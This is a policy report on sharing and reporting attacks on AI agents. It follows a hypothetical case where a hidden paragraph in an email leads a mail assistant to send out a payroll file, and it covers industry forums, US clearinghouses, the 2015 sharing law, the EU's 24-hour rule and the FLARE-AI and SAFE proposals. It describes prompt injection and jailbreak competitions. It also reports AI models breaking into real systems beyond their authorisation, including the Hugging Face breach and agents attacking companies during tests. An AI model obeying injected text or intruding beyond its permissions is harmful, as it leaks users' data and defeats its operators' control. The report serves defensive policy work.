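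Some fixes are delayed even though the vendor already knows about the flaw. According to Willison, Google listed data theft through the browser agent in its coding tool Antigravity as a known issue that it was working to fix, so researchers could not claim a reward for reporting it. Customers still needed to know that the product they were using had an open flaw. Willison advised them to give coding agents only passwords and keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief would gain little.

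The claim that defence is slower because attack techniques aren't shared is therefore most convincing for new attacks on strong models, which few people outside the company concerned and the two government institutes can see. Makers of weaker models, and the businesses that build on those models, would probably benefit most from sharing. The claim is weak for old attacks with known remedies, such as the image link, because companies had the information and were slow to use it.

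Willison (2026) acknowledged in June that training has made the best models much harder to attack, after some 6,000 attempts failed in a test. He still advised against using an agent wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through. Sending out a payroll file would do such damage, and Priya's employer could remove the assistant's access to the file today, without waiting for another company's incident report.

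## Exchange inside closed groups and through government

Gray Swan gave its full set of attacks to two government institutes and kept most of them from everyone else. Other channels for sharing attacks on AI are similarly closed. In the United States, leading developers share information through a private forum. The government has a working clearinghouse for software flaws and a task force that has discussed how to get companies to report attacks, and it plans a centre for AI threats. Priya's security officer would probably not get a warning about the white paragraph from any of them.

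### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its founding mandate includes setting up secure channels for sharing information, according to the slides it presented on 14 May 2026 at NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

The Forum's information sharing covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in models, and the Forum's examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning. Text that hijacks agents would also fit this category. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, so a member might share an attacker's route or the technical traces of an intruder. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

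The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting and incident response:

| Activity | What happens | Who is involved | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Organisations exchange safety knowledge so that others can learn from it and prevent harm | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in all directions | Continuously |
| Incident reporting | A company formally notifies a designated authority of a qualifying incident | Usually industry, reporting to the authority | Afterwards, within a set period |
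| Incident response | Teams contain an incident, limit the damage and recover | The company's own teams and affected parties | As soon as someone identifies the incident |

People who complain that companies "don't share" may mean any of these. If Priya's employer reported the theft to a regulator, other companies still wouldn't have the white paragraph to search for. A law that requires reports therefore creates an exchange only if the regulator passes on what it learns.

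The Forum also warned against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations. If telling rivals about an odd attack started a legal deadline before a developer knew whether anyone had been harmed, its lawyers would tell its engineers to wait, and the rivals would hear about the attack later or not at all. The Forum represents companies that would have to file such reports, so it has an interest in keeping the duties narrow. Its warning is still sound when sharing itself triggers the obligation. But a company that has lost its customers' data should not escape a duty to report the loss because it also told a competitor.

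A small group can protect many products because a few developers make the models behind them. If one of these developers learns of an attack through the Forum and trains its next model to resist it, every customer benefits without doing anything. But a model developer can't fix a chat product that loads images from any website, or an assistant that can open the payroll file. Most of the companies that could fix these products are outside the Forum, and so are the researchers who might check the fixes. The Forum gave the workshop no figures on how much its members share or what they have changed as a result, so outsiders can't judge how well the sharing works.

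### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed a wider channel in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the plan directed the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director to set up an ISAC for AI. The ISAC would share information about threats to AI security across US critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. AI companies would probably exchange warnings there and brief the government, which could then alert businesses.

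This would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, so a bank's warning about a faulty assistant could more easily reach its maker or a hospital that uses it.

The centre was still a plan in February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline. He called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). More than 16 months after proposing the centre, the government does not appear to have opened it.

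Some of the delay may come from doubts about whether a new body is needed. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by the information technology sector's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing centres. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but existing centres do have members, staff and confidentiality agreements, and a new one could take years to earn the same trust. However, a bank and a hospital could report the same hidden paragraph to different centres, and nobody would connect the two reports unless the centres compared them.

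Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry would not set up a parallel group. Another organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. It announced its launch in October 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), with two former Homeland Security officials among the speakers. It appears to be private, and a company looking for the federal centre could easily confuse the two.

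The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. Recognised sectors can get free services such as help with incidents and up-to-date threat intelligence. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to add AI, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. A former Homeland Security official told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would set off a turf war. The proposed sector would include organisations whose main purpose is to develop or run AI systems. Priya's employer is a manufacturer that only uses an AI assistant, so it would gain little directly.

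Meanwhile, CISA already has a voluntary procedure. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a playbook for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of companies and agencies that work together on security. The playbook covers how to share AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what protects the information, and what CISA does when it receives a report. On paper this is close to what the critics ask for. But it depends on an agency with enough people to analyse the reports, and CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump, according to McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

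### Gold Eagle and flaws in ordinary software

The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. It is already running, but it deals with a different problem: advanced models can find flaws in software at scale, and officials worry that criminals will use them against banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The government wants defenders to find the flaws first.

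In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the Treasury to set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse with other agencies and volunteers from industry. They are to coordinate software scanning, confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities.

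This scheme covers flaws that AI finds in any program, whereas in Priya's case the AI agent was the target. A patch normally closes a Gold Eagle case, but nobody has a patch that stops a model from treating a stranger's text as an instruction. The white paragraph is also a message that exploits a software flaw rather than a flaw itself, and it could be useful against several products at once.

The two problems overlap, because many of the threats in CoSAI's MCP catalogue are conventional. A server that passes unsafe input to a command line could go through Gold Eagle like any other faulty program. The software flaws behind the Hugging Face breach could also go through it, though not the models' readiness to exploit them.

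It isn't clear who benefits from Gold Eagle, an AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. The Treasury houses it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the government had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists further gaps in the announcement, including how long participants would keep findings to themselves and whether a software company could tell customers outside the programme about a flaw in its own product. If the company couldn't, a small customer might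 go on using a program that dozens of larger companies knew to be unsafe.

Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful to a security team with thousands of open flaws, but would do very little for one that wants to know what attackers are writing to mail assistants this week. The day after the launch, Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for another body, an AI threat fusion centre.

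### A task force without CISA

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). At their first meeting, the members set up three subcommittees, including one on incident reporting and response.

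The task force met again on 12 November. Members discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. The meeting produced no new rule or legal protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Members were discussing "AI-powered" attacks, in which the attacker uses AI. An attack on a company's own agent might not count as one, although standards for developers could well cover it.

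The White House AI task force does not include CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted CISA's absence when Trump announced the group. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency had already played a secondary role in the government's response to AI hacking in the spring.

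Its absence need not be fatal. An intelligence chief can get agencies to cooperate in ways a weakened CISA probably can't, and CISA remains a partner in Gold Eagle. But a company may be more comfortable admitting an attack to a civilian agency it has dealt with for years than to a group under the head of US intelligence. A task force in Washington also has little contact with small firms.

### Why lawyers advise silence

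A lawyer for Priya's employer would probably think of liability first. If her colleagues sued, their lawyers would ask for a frank account of how the assistant got access to the payroll file and who approved it. A regulator might want that account too.

The suppliers worry more about antitrust law. Rivals can exchange attack texts without harming competition, but if five makers of mail assistants agreed to hold back a feature until all of them had a defence, a customer could accuse them of collusion. Some lawyers will prefer to keep engineers out of the meeting to avoid that risk.

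Confidentiality is an obstacle to sharing even when everybody wants to help. The mailbox contains other people's messages. The supplier's contract may forbid the customer to reveal how the product works, and a full list of tool requests would partly reveal it. An internal investigation may contain legal advice that could lose its protection once outsiders read it.

For years, companies could discuss threats with the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, created in 2006. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026 to expand information sharing. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the new charter leaves out the liability protections industry valued most in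 the old one. Under the old framework, executives felt able to discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. In February, the think tank FDD (2026) had asked the government to explain how the new protections would compare with the old ones.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015", which has the same initials as the agency. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another or with the federal government for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of getting round a security control. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

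The Act deals with all three of the lawyer's worries, within limits. Nobody can sue a company merely for sharing an indicator under the Act's rules. Competitors who exchange indicators for security purposes do not break antitrust law, though the exemption doesn't cover fixing prices or dividing up a market. A company that shares with the government keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege, and the public can't obtain the information through a freedom-of-information request. Regulators generally can't use it to take action against the company's lawful activities.

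Congress wrote these definitions years before companies used AI agents, so applying them to prompts is a matter of interpretation. The wording is broad enough to cover a good deal:

| What a company might share | Does the Act plausibly cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The white paragraph and the address that received the file | Yes | They help to identify the attack and describe how it got round the company's controls |
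| The assistant's sequence of tool requests | Probably | It shows how the attack worked and what harm it did |
| A filter or approval rule that stops the attack | Yes | It is a defensive measure |
| The names and salaries in the payroll file | No | A company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat |
| A jailbreak that breaks only a chatbot's consumer terms of use | Probably not | The Act excludes actions that do nothing more than violate such terms |
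| An agent's accidental deletion of a database | Doubtful | There may have been no unauthorised effort to harm the system |

The Hugging Face breach would be partly covered. The intrusion was plainly unauthorised from Hugging Face's side, so the company could share traces of it as indicators. OpenAI's most useful lessons were about how it rewarded its models in training and how a warning failed to reach the right people. Those lessons are much harder to describe as threat indicators, though another developer might learn more from them than from the traces.

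The Act also protects only the sharing of information about an attack. It doesn't cover the mistakes that made the attack possible, so Priya's colleagues could still sue over their leaked salaries. Nor does it protect a wide-ranging conversation about why managers gave the assistant so much access, the kind that ANCHOR-CI's predecessor made easier.

Companies that share indicators with the federal government are also generally protected from lawsuits only if they use the Department of Homeland Security's system, with some exceptions, including one for communications with their own regulators. Gold Eagle, however, is at the Treasury. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities to it could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The government could reduce that worry with little effort by publishing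 clear guidance on which submissions the Act protects.

In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December, the date Congress had set in a September stopgap funding law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Act has lapsed a handful of times in two years and survived on short extensions, according to Matishak (2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, running to 19 March, that would extend the Act again.

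Most users of the law want it to last. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend it to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier.

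A lapse would make new sharing riskier, though information that companies had already shared would stay protected. The uncertainty does some harm even while the law is in force. A company that wants to build an automatic exchange of attacks on agents needs contracts, software and staff for several years, but its lawyers can currently promise legal cover for less than a week.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

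Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours. Both go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, as Constantin reports. Most of the regulation's other duties begin in December 2027.

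If Priya's employer were in the EU, this duty would not apply to it, because it uses the assistant but didn't make it. It would probably have to report the leaked salaries under data protection law, but that report is mainly about the people affected. The supplier might have to report the theft if it learned of the theft and the assistant counts as a product. A service that runs entirely on the supplier's own machines may not count as one. Constantin points out that the regulation governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. If the fault was the broad access that Priya's employer allowed, the supplier could argue that its product had no vulnerability to report.

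The rule also requires that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. Researchers found EchoLeak and there is no evidence that criminals used it, so an identical discovery today would not start the 24-hour deadline. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face breach would, because the intruder was a model that no person had directed to break in.

The EU asks for very little within its 24-hour deadline, although the deadline looks like the kind the Frontier Model Forum warned against, since it leaves no time for thorough analysis. A manufacturer can report that someone is exploiting a flaw and work out the cause later. OpenAI, for example, did not trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models until days after the disclosure. For agents, even 72 hours may be too short to establish why a model followed one message and ignored another, so the authorities will have to accept some fairly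 uncertain notifications.

The larger limitation is that manufacturers are not required to send details of an attack to a rival whose assistant has the same weakness. They must report to the authorities and inform affected users, who may get advice on protecting themselves. In the Forum's terms, the EU has created incident reporting, but sharing between companies still depends on what the authorities pass on.

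### Publishing attacks or holding them back

Every closed channel leaves out researchers who don't work for a member and small companies that use agents. The simplest remedy is to publish the attacks. Priya's security officer has no seat in the Forum and no time for weekly calls, but she can read a web page and search the company's mailboxes for a suspicious paragraph. Outside researchers can use published attacks to test whether a supplier's repair works. The studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed suggest that these researchers have too little such material.

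Publication also pressures suppliers. OpenAI had privately decided not to fix the image-link flaw in ChatGPT, and customers could not have known this without Rehberger's and Willison's posts.

The case for secrecy is stronger for agents than for most software. When a supplier patches an ordinary flaw, the published attack gradually becomes less useful as customers install the patch. A text that exploits a general weakness in how models follow instructions can stay useful for much longer. Publishing the "holodeck" texts from Gray Swan's competition word for word would have given fraudsters a tool that only a skilled attacker could make.

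Secrecy may also make companies more candid. A supplier is more likely to tell five competitors that its filter failed if none of them can quote it in an advertisement. MITRE's confidential incident sharing, among other schemes, is based on this reasoning, which is plausible but very hard for outsiders to check without figures from MITRE or the Forum.

Experience with ordinary software doesn't fully support either side. The usual practice is to keep a flaw secret while the supplier prepares a fix and then publish it, much as happened with EchoLeak. Governments still favour this approach. In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance, which Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* links to a continuing push for coordinated disclosure.

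Secrecy about a flaw has to end at some point, because suppliers can otherwise put off fixing it indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives suppliers 90 days to fix them. Flaws in agents may never be completely fixed, so a fixed deadline matters more for agents than for ordinary software, even though publication at the deadline will do more harm.

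Publishing an attack technique does not guarantee a quick repair either, as the history of the image link shows. Small deployers and researchers got the information they needed, but publication could not ensure that suppliers read it.

Ordinary disclosure shows that a warning, like a CVE record, need not contain a working attack, and this lesson carries over well to agents. A public notice could explain that text in an email can make a certain assistant search a drive and send files, and list which permissions to remove. Priya's officer could act on that the same day. The exact text of the attack could go to suppliers and vetted testers, who need it to see whether their defences work.

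The drawback of this compromise is that the wording of an attack often matters to a defender. A description such as "hidden instructions in an email" covers thousands of attacks that work for different reasons. If a notice explains the trick clearly enough to be useful, a competent attacker can probably rebuild it, though withholding the wording will still stop some less competent attackers.

The decision to publish an attack should probably depend, in most cases, on whether criminals already have it. If researchers have found a text that nobody else is known to use, holding it back for a few months protects people. The white paragraph was different, because a stranger had already sent it and could have sent it to many other companies that morning. Keeping it secret would have protected only the attacker and perhaps the supplier's reputation. Her employer should have been able to remove the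 personal details and publish the rest at once.

Somebody has to decide who may see the attacks that do need to stay private. A group that admits only large developers will keep its secrets well but leave out most of the companies that build on their models, while one that admits every business with a mail assistant will eventually admit a criminal. FLARE-AI and SAFE, two proposals for more open reporting, would both have to decide whom to admit.

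## Two proposals for open reporting, FLARE-AI and SAFE

FLARE-AI is a shared form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and it has a public demonstration version. Anyone can use it without becoming a member, and the person who fills it in chooses who receives the report. SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, was still a draft in early December 2026. It would be a membership scheme in which companies report their own incidents in confidence and a central body looks for lessons in them.

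### Twelve forms for one flaw

FLARE-AI's designers, led by researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face, repeatedly met people who had found a flaw affecting several developers' models and didn't know where to report it. These people often had to fill in several forms, each with different questions. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 of the best-known forms from AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents.

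The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, has seven fields, and the longest, MITRE's, has 53. Many fields are optional. The number required ranges from four on the same OpenAI form to as many as 20 on CISA's. MITRE requires 15, which is a lot for volunteers to fill in.

Developers have good reasons to want detail. A report that "Claude" has a flaw is hard to act on, because Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. But each extra question puts some people off. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that reporters asked for a short form and recipients for a full one.

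Of the 12 forms, the four that belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take reports only about the company's own systems. Google sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories but accepts reports of only three in its vulnerability programme. Only three of the 12 forms let the reporter stay anonymous.

The designers also looked at what happens to reports after submission. Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but the designers found "little evidence" that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. This is some of the most direct evidence that reports of attacks stay with the company that first receives them. It isn't conclusive, because a survey of forms and policies would probably miss anything developers share through the Frontier Model Forum.

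### From three questions to a finished report

Priya's security officer could use FLARE-AI to report the payroll theft. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The officer would answer yes to the first two and no to the third. If she answered yes to the third, the form would direct her to the proper authorities instead of taking her report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

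The reporter's answers determine which questions come next. The form asks about a malicious actor only when malicious use is plausible, so someone reporting an ordinary malfunction skips that part. Six fields are required, and a thorough report can have up to 30. By the designers' count, the form covers 22 kinds of information, more than any of the 12 forms they surveyed, but they also chose which kinds to count.

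The officer then has to choose the type of flaw. The categories draw on OWASP's Top 10 lists, which the designers picked because they are widely recognised and regularly updated. She would probably choose prompt injection. A supplier with hundreds of reports can use that label to find the ones its prompt injection team should read, and a database can group her case with similar ones from other products. The report can also include the white paragraph and the steps to repeat the attack, so a recipient can test its own assistant.

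No other shared list is used so directly to pass information about attacks between organisations. But the label has the weaknesses of the list it comes from. The designers cite OWASP's work from 2024, which predates the Agentic Top 10, so the officer may not find "goal hijack" among the options. The code is open source, so anyone who runs a copy can add categories for agents or switch to another taxonomy.

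The officer completes the form in eight steps, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and gets a report that software can read and the form can route to the right organisations. If the report names a model, the form adds its developer and the relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list. She can choose from dozens of recipients, or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not store a central copy, so thieves have less reason to attack it.

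One possible recipient of FLARE-AI reports is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and suppliers agree on how and when to disclose a flaw. Its experts review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes to alert suppliers and users. A single note could link the separate CVE numbers that the white paragraph might get on unrelated assistants.

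### What a better form can't fix

FLARE-AI only sends reports outwards. The officer can warn dozens of companies at once, but she won't get a warning back unless a recipient decides to publish one. Recipients don't have to reply, fix anything or tell their customers. She also loses control of the report once she sends it, because each recipient follows its own publication rules.

A single form that reaches dozens of companies could also attract false or careless reports. The designers acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the distribution system. They also expect large companies to benefit more than small ones, since large companies can afford to connect their own systems to it.

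The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They did ask security researchers to use early versions to report real flaws, then fixed the confusing terms and missing "unknown" options that these tests exposed. The tests provide useful evidence about the form but little evidence about whether developers will act on the reports.

Priya's employer would also have to make any legally required report separately, because FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators.

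### The alliance behind SAFE

FLARE-AI is mainly useful to outsiders who find a flaw. They usually can't see the supplier's logs, the version of its filters or the warnings its staff ignored. SAFE is meant to collect that kind of evidence from the companies themselves.

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, less than a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the alliance's purpose as building and sharing open tools for AI security. By 4 August the alliance had grown from about two dozen founding members to more than 120, including Intel, Visa and BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

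The alliance published the SAFE draft the same day and asked for comments. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the alliance's governance from Nvidia on 2 September. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) argues that companies often investigate AI incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves, and that no widely adopted framework exists for sharing them.

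THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that SAFE was still a proposal after the move. In early September, the alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, also listed it as the current request for comments. As of early December, the alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version or started taking reports, so the draft's duties and deadlines are not yet binding.

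### What members would have to report

Members would report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- An AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" under the draft, so a developer would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule matters because several agents had attacked real companies that summer during tests that were supposed to be closed.

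The rule also avoids a problem with the government's October practices, which exclude cases caused by prompt injection from "control incidents". Under SAFE, a company whose assistant leaks a payroll file has to report the leak whether a prompt injection in a stranger's email caused it or the model did it on its own, and the company can work out the cause later.

Members would also report certain near misses. Suppose a customer of the same supplier had turned on an approval step, and an employee there refused the assistant's request to send a file. Regulators wouldn't normally hear of this because nothing leaked. But another supplier would learn from the report that the attack is circulating and that the approval step stopped it at least once.

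For each incident, members would preserve the prompts, the tool calls, the logs and the versions of the model and its safeguards. THE Journal also lists configurations, credentials, approvals and a full timeline, among other things. Reviewers would also check whether a cloud, data or testing partner had undermined a control the company relied on. This is far more than most incident reports contain. It would also attract thieves, so SAFE would need very good protection for whatever it collected.

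SAFE would compare the cases and recommend controls for recurring failures. After an agent got into a real system by mistake, for example, it might recommend blocking all network connections except approved ones, or stopping an agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. It could also publish tests and detection rules. Priya's officer could use a detection rule immediately, because her software could search the company's logs for the same pattern.

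### One theft on SAFE's timetable

Suppose the draft were in force and the supplier of Priya's assistant were a member. The assistant sends the payroll file to the stranger on Thursday 15 October 2026. Nobody notices until Wednesday 21 October, when Priya's employer finds the email in a log and calls the supplier. The supplier searches its records that afternoon and finds that the white paragraph has reached 40 customers and that two others have also lost files.

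The table counts from 21 October. The 72-hour limit for telling customers comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the other deadlines from Axios.

| Latest date | Duty in the draft | What the supplier might do |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 24 October | Tell customers within 72 hours, and affected organisations as soon as possible | Warn the two other companies that lost files, and preferably all 40 |
| Tuesday 27 October | Send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days | Send the white paragraph, the tool calls and the model version, and list what it doesn't yet know |
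| Friday 20 November | Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate | Describe the attack and the permissions that made it possible, without naming customers |
| Tuesday 19 January 2027 | Give an update on fixes within 90 days | State whether sending a file now needs a person's approval |

If the deadlines had been counted from the theft, the 72 hours would have ended on Sunday 18 October, three days before anyone knew about it, and the confidential report would have been due on the day of discovery. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives a supplier that seldom checks its logs a later deadline than one that checks every day. The final rules should therefore define discovery precisely.

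The first deadlines seem reasonable. Four business days is enough time to collect the email and the logs, though probably not to explain why the model followed the email's instructions. OpenAI went public only a day after tracing the Hugging Face breach to its models. But thirty days is much too long for a warning about an email that is still circulating.

SAFE would notify affected parties. These plainly include the customers that lost files, but it is less clear whether they include a rival supplier whose assistant has the same weakness and, as far as anyone knows, hasn't been attacked. If they don't, the rival might hear nothing until 20 November, or later if the supplier decides that a public report isn't appropriate. SAFE could solve this by sending all members a short confidential alert as soon as it has the attack text, and the analysis when it is ready.

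### The comparison with aviation

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of how an industry can learn from its failures, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE is modelled on it. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using NASA's system. Another radio call had drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He took it as permission and briefly flew without clearance through a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day, so he reported it.

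He could report honestly because the report went to NASA, which can't punish pilots and has no commercial interest in the result. NASA also protected his identity. Because he reported promptly, he got limited immunity from the aviation regulator for a violation he hadn't intended. Any pilot can read the lessons in NASA's public database and safety bulletins.

SAFE has only part of this. Its draft calls for neutral operation, with no single company or part of the industry in control, and the move from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation helped. But the Foundation was a founding partner of the alliance, and many other members sell AI or security products. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public-interest institutions to have a say in how SAFE classifies incidents and distributes its lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential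 reports. He spent part of his career at the UN, so he may overrate what such institutions would add, but they could still help reach countries where few companies belong to the alliance.

A company's identity is harder to protect than Accascina's was. There are many pilots but only a few developers of leading models, so describing the model may reveal the company. The first SAFE report would be confidential, but SAFE would also expect members to publish a factual report about many incidents within a month, which NASA doesn't ask of pilots. In those cases, the company couldn't expect to stay anonymous for long.

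SAFE also cannot offer immunity, and it is uncertain how much it would publish. Accascina proposes that, by default, reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers but would not decide alone what to withhold. That seems right, because a company can easily convince itself that a fact is dangerous when it is only embarrassing.

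Justin Boitano, the Nvidia executive, compares the software around an agent to a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison is a good argument for keeping logs, but it mixes flight recorders with NASA's reporting system. Flight recorders mainly serve official investigations of accidents and serious incidents, which don't need the airline's consent. NASA's system relies on people volunteering accounts of mistakes that nobody else may have noticed. SAFE is meant to serve both purposes through voluntary participation.

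### Seven ways to compare reporting systems

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks beyond aviation. It identifies seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ and examines nine systems from safety-critical industries for lessons the United States could apply to AI. The table compares NASA's system and the two proposals on those dimensions.

| Dimension | NASA's system | SAFE draft | FLARE-AI |
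|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learn from mistakes before they cause accidents | Turn recurring failures into shared controls | Get each flaw to everyone who can act on it |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots and others in aviation, to NASA | Member organisations, to SAFE | Anyone, to recipients of their choice |
| Type of incident | Aviation safety problems | Security incidents involving AI | Any flaw in an AI system |
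| How far the risk has turned into harm | Mostly near misses and small failures | Incidents and certain near misses | Anything from a possible danger to actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, with duties for members | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | NASA protects the reporter's identity | A confidential first report, often followed by a public one | Reporters need not identify themselves |
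| What happens afterwards | A public database and bulletins | Analysis, notices and recommended controls | Each recipient decides |

FLARE-AI is closer to NASA's system in allowing anonymity, while SAFE is closer in how it handles analysis. SAFE would offer little help to an engineer who saw a near miss that her employer didn't want to report, because its duties fall on organisations. She could report it anonymously through FLARE-AI, but that might break her contract, and nobody would be responsible for comparing her report with similar cases.

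The two proposals could support each other if SAFE accepted reports in FLARE-AI's format. Otherwise SAFE will add another reporting form, and companies will have to describe the same incident again.

The study also discusses mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels. For AI agents, combining the two probably makes sense. The law could require reports of serious harm, while a confidential channel collects near misses that no regulator could detect. SAFE's draft treats serious harm and near misses in much the same way, and compliance with its duty to report near misses will be very hard to check.

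### No safe harbour

Lawyers are likely to object to SAFE because it would have companies describe their own failures, and the draft has no safe harbour, a legal protection for those who report in good faith. The 2015 information-sharing law would cover some of the attack data, but not the mistakes that let the attack succeed, which SAFE's reviews are meant to examine.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios a week after the proposal came out that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies "want to share". At that point, no member had yet had to report a serious incident under the proposal. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of exchanging threat information. That habit covers attack texts and suspicious addresses well, but it gives less reason to expect companies to disclose their own negligence.

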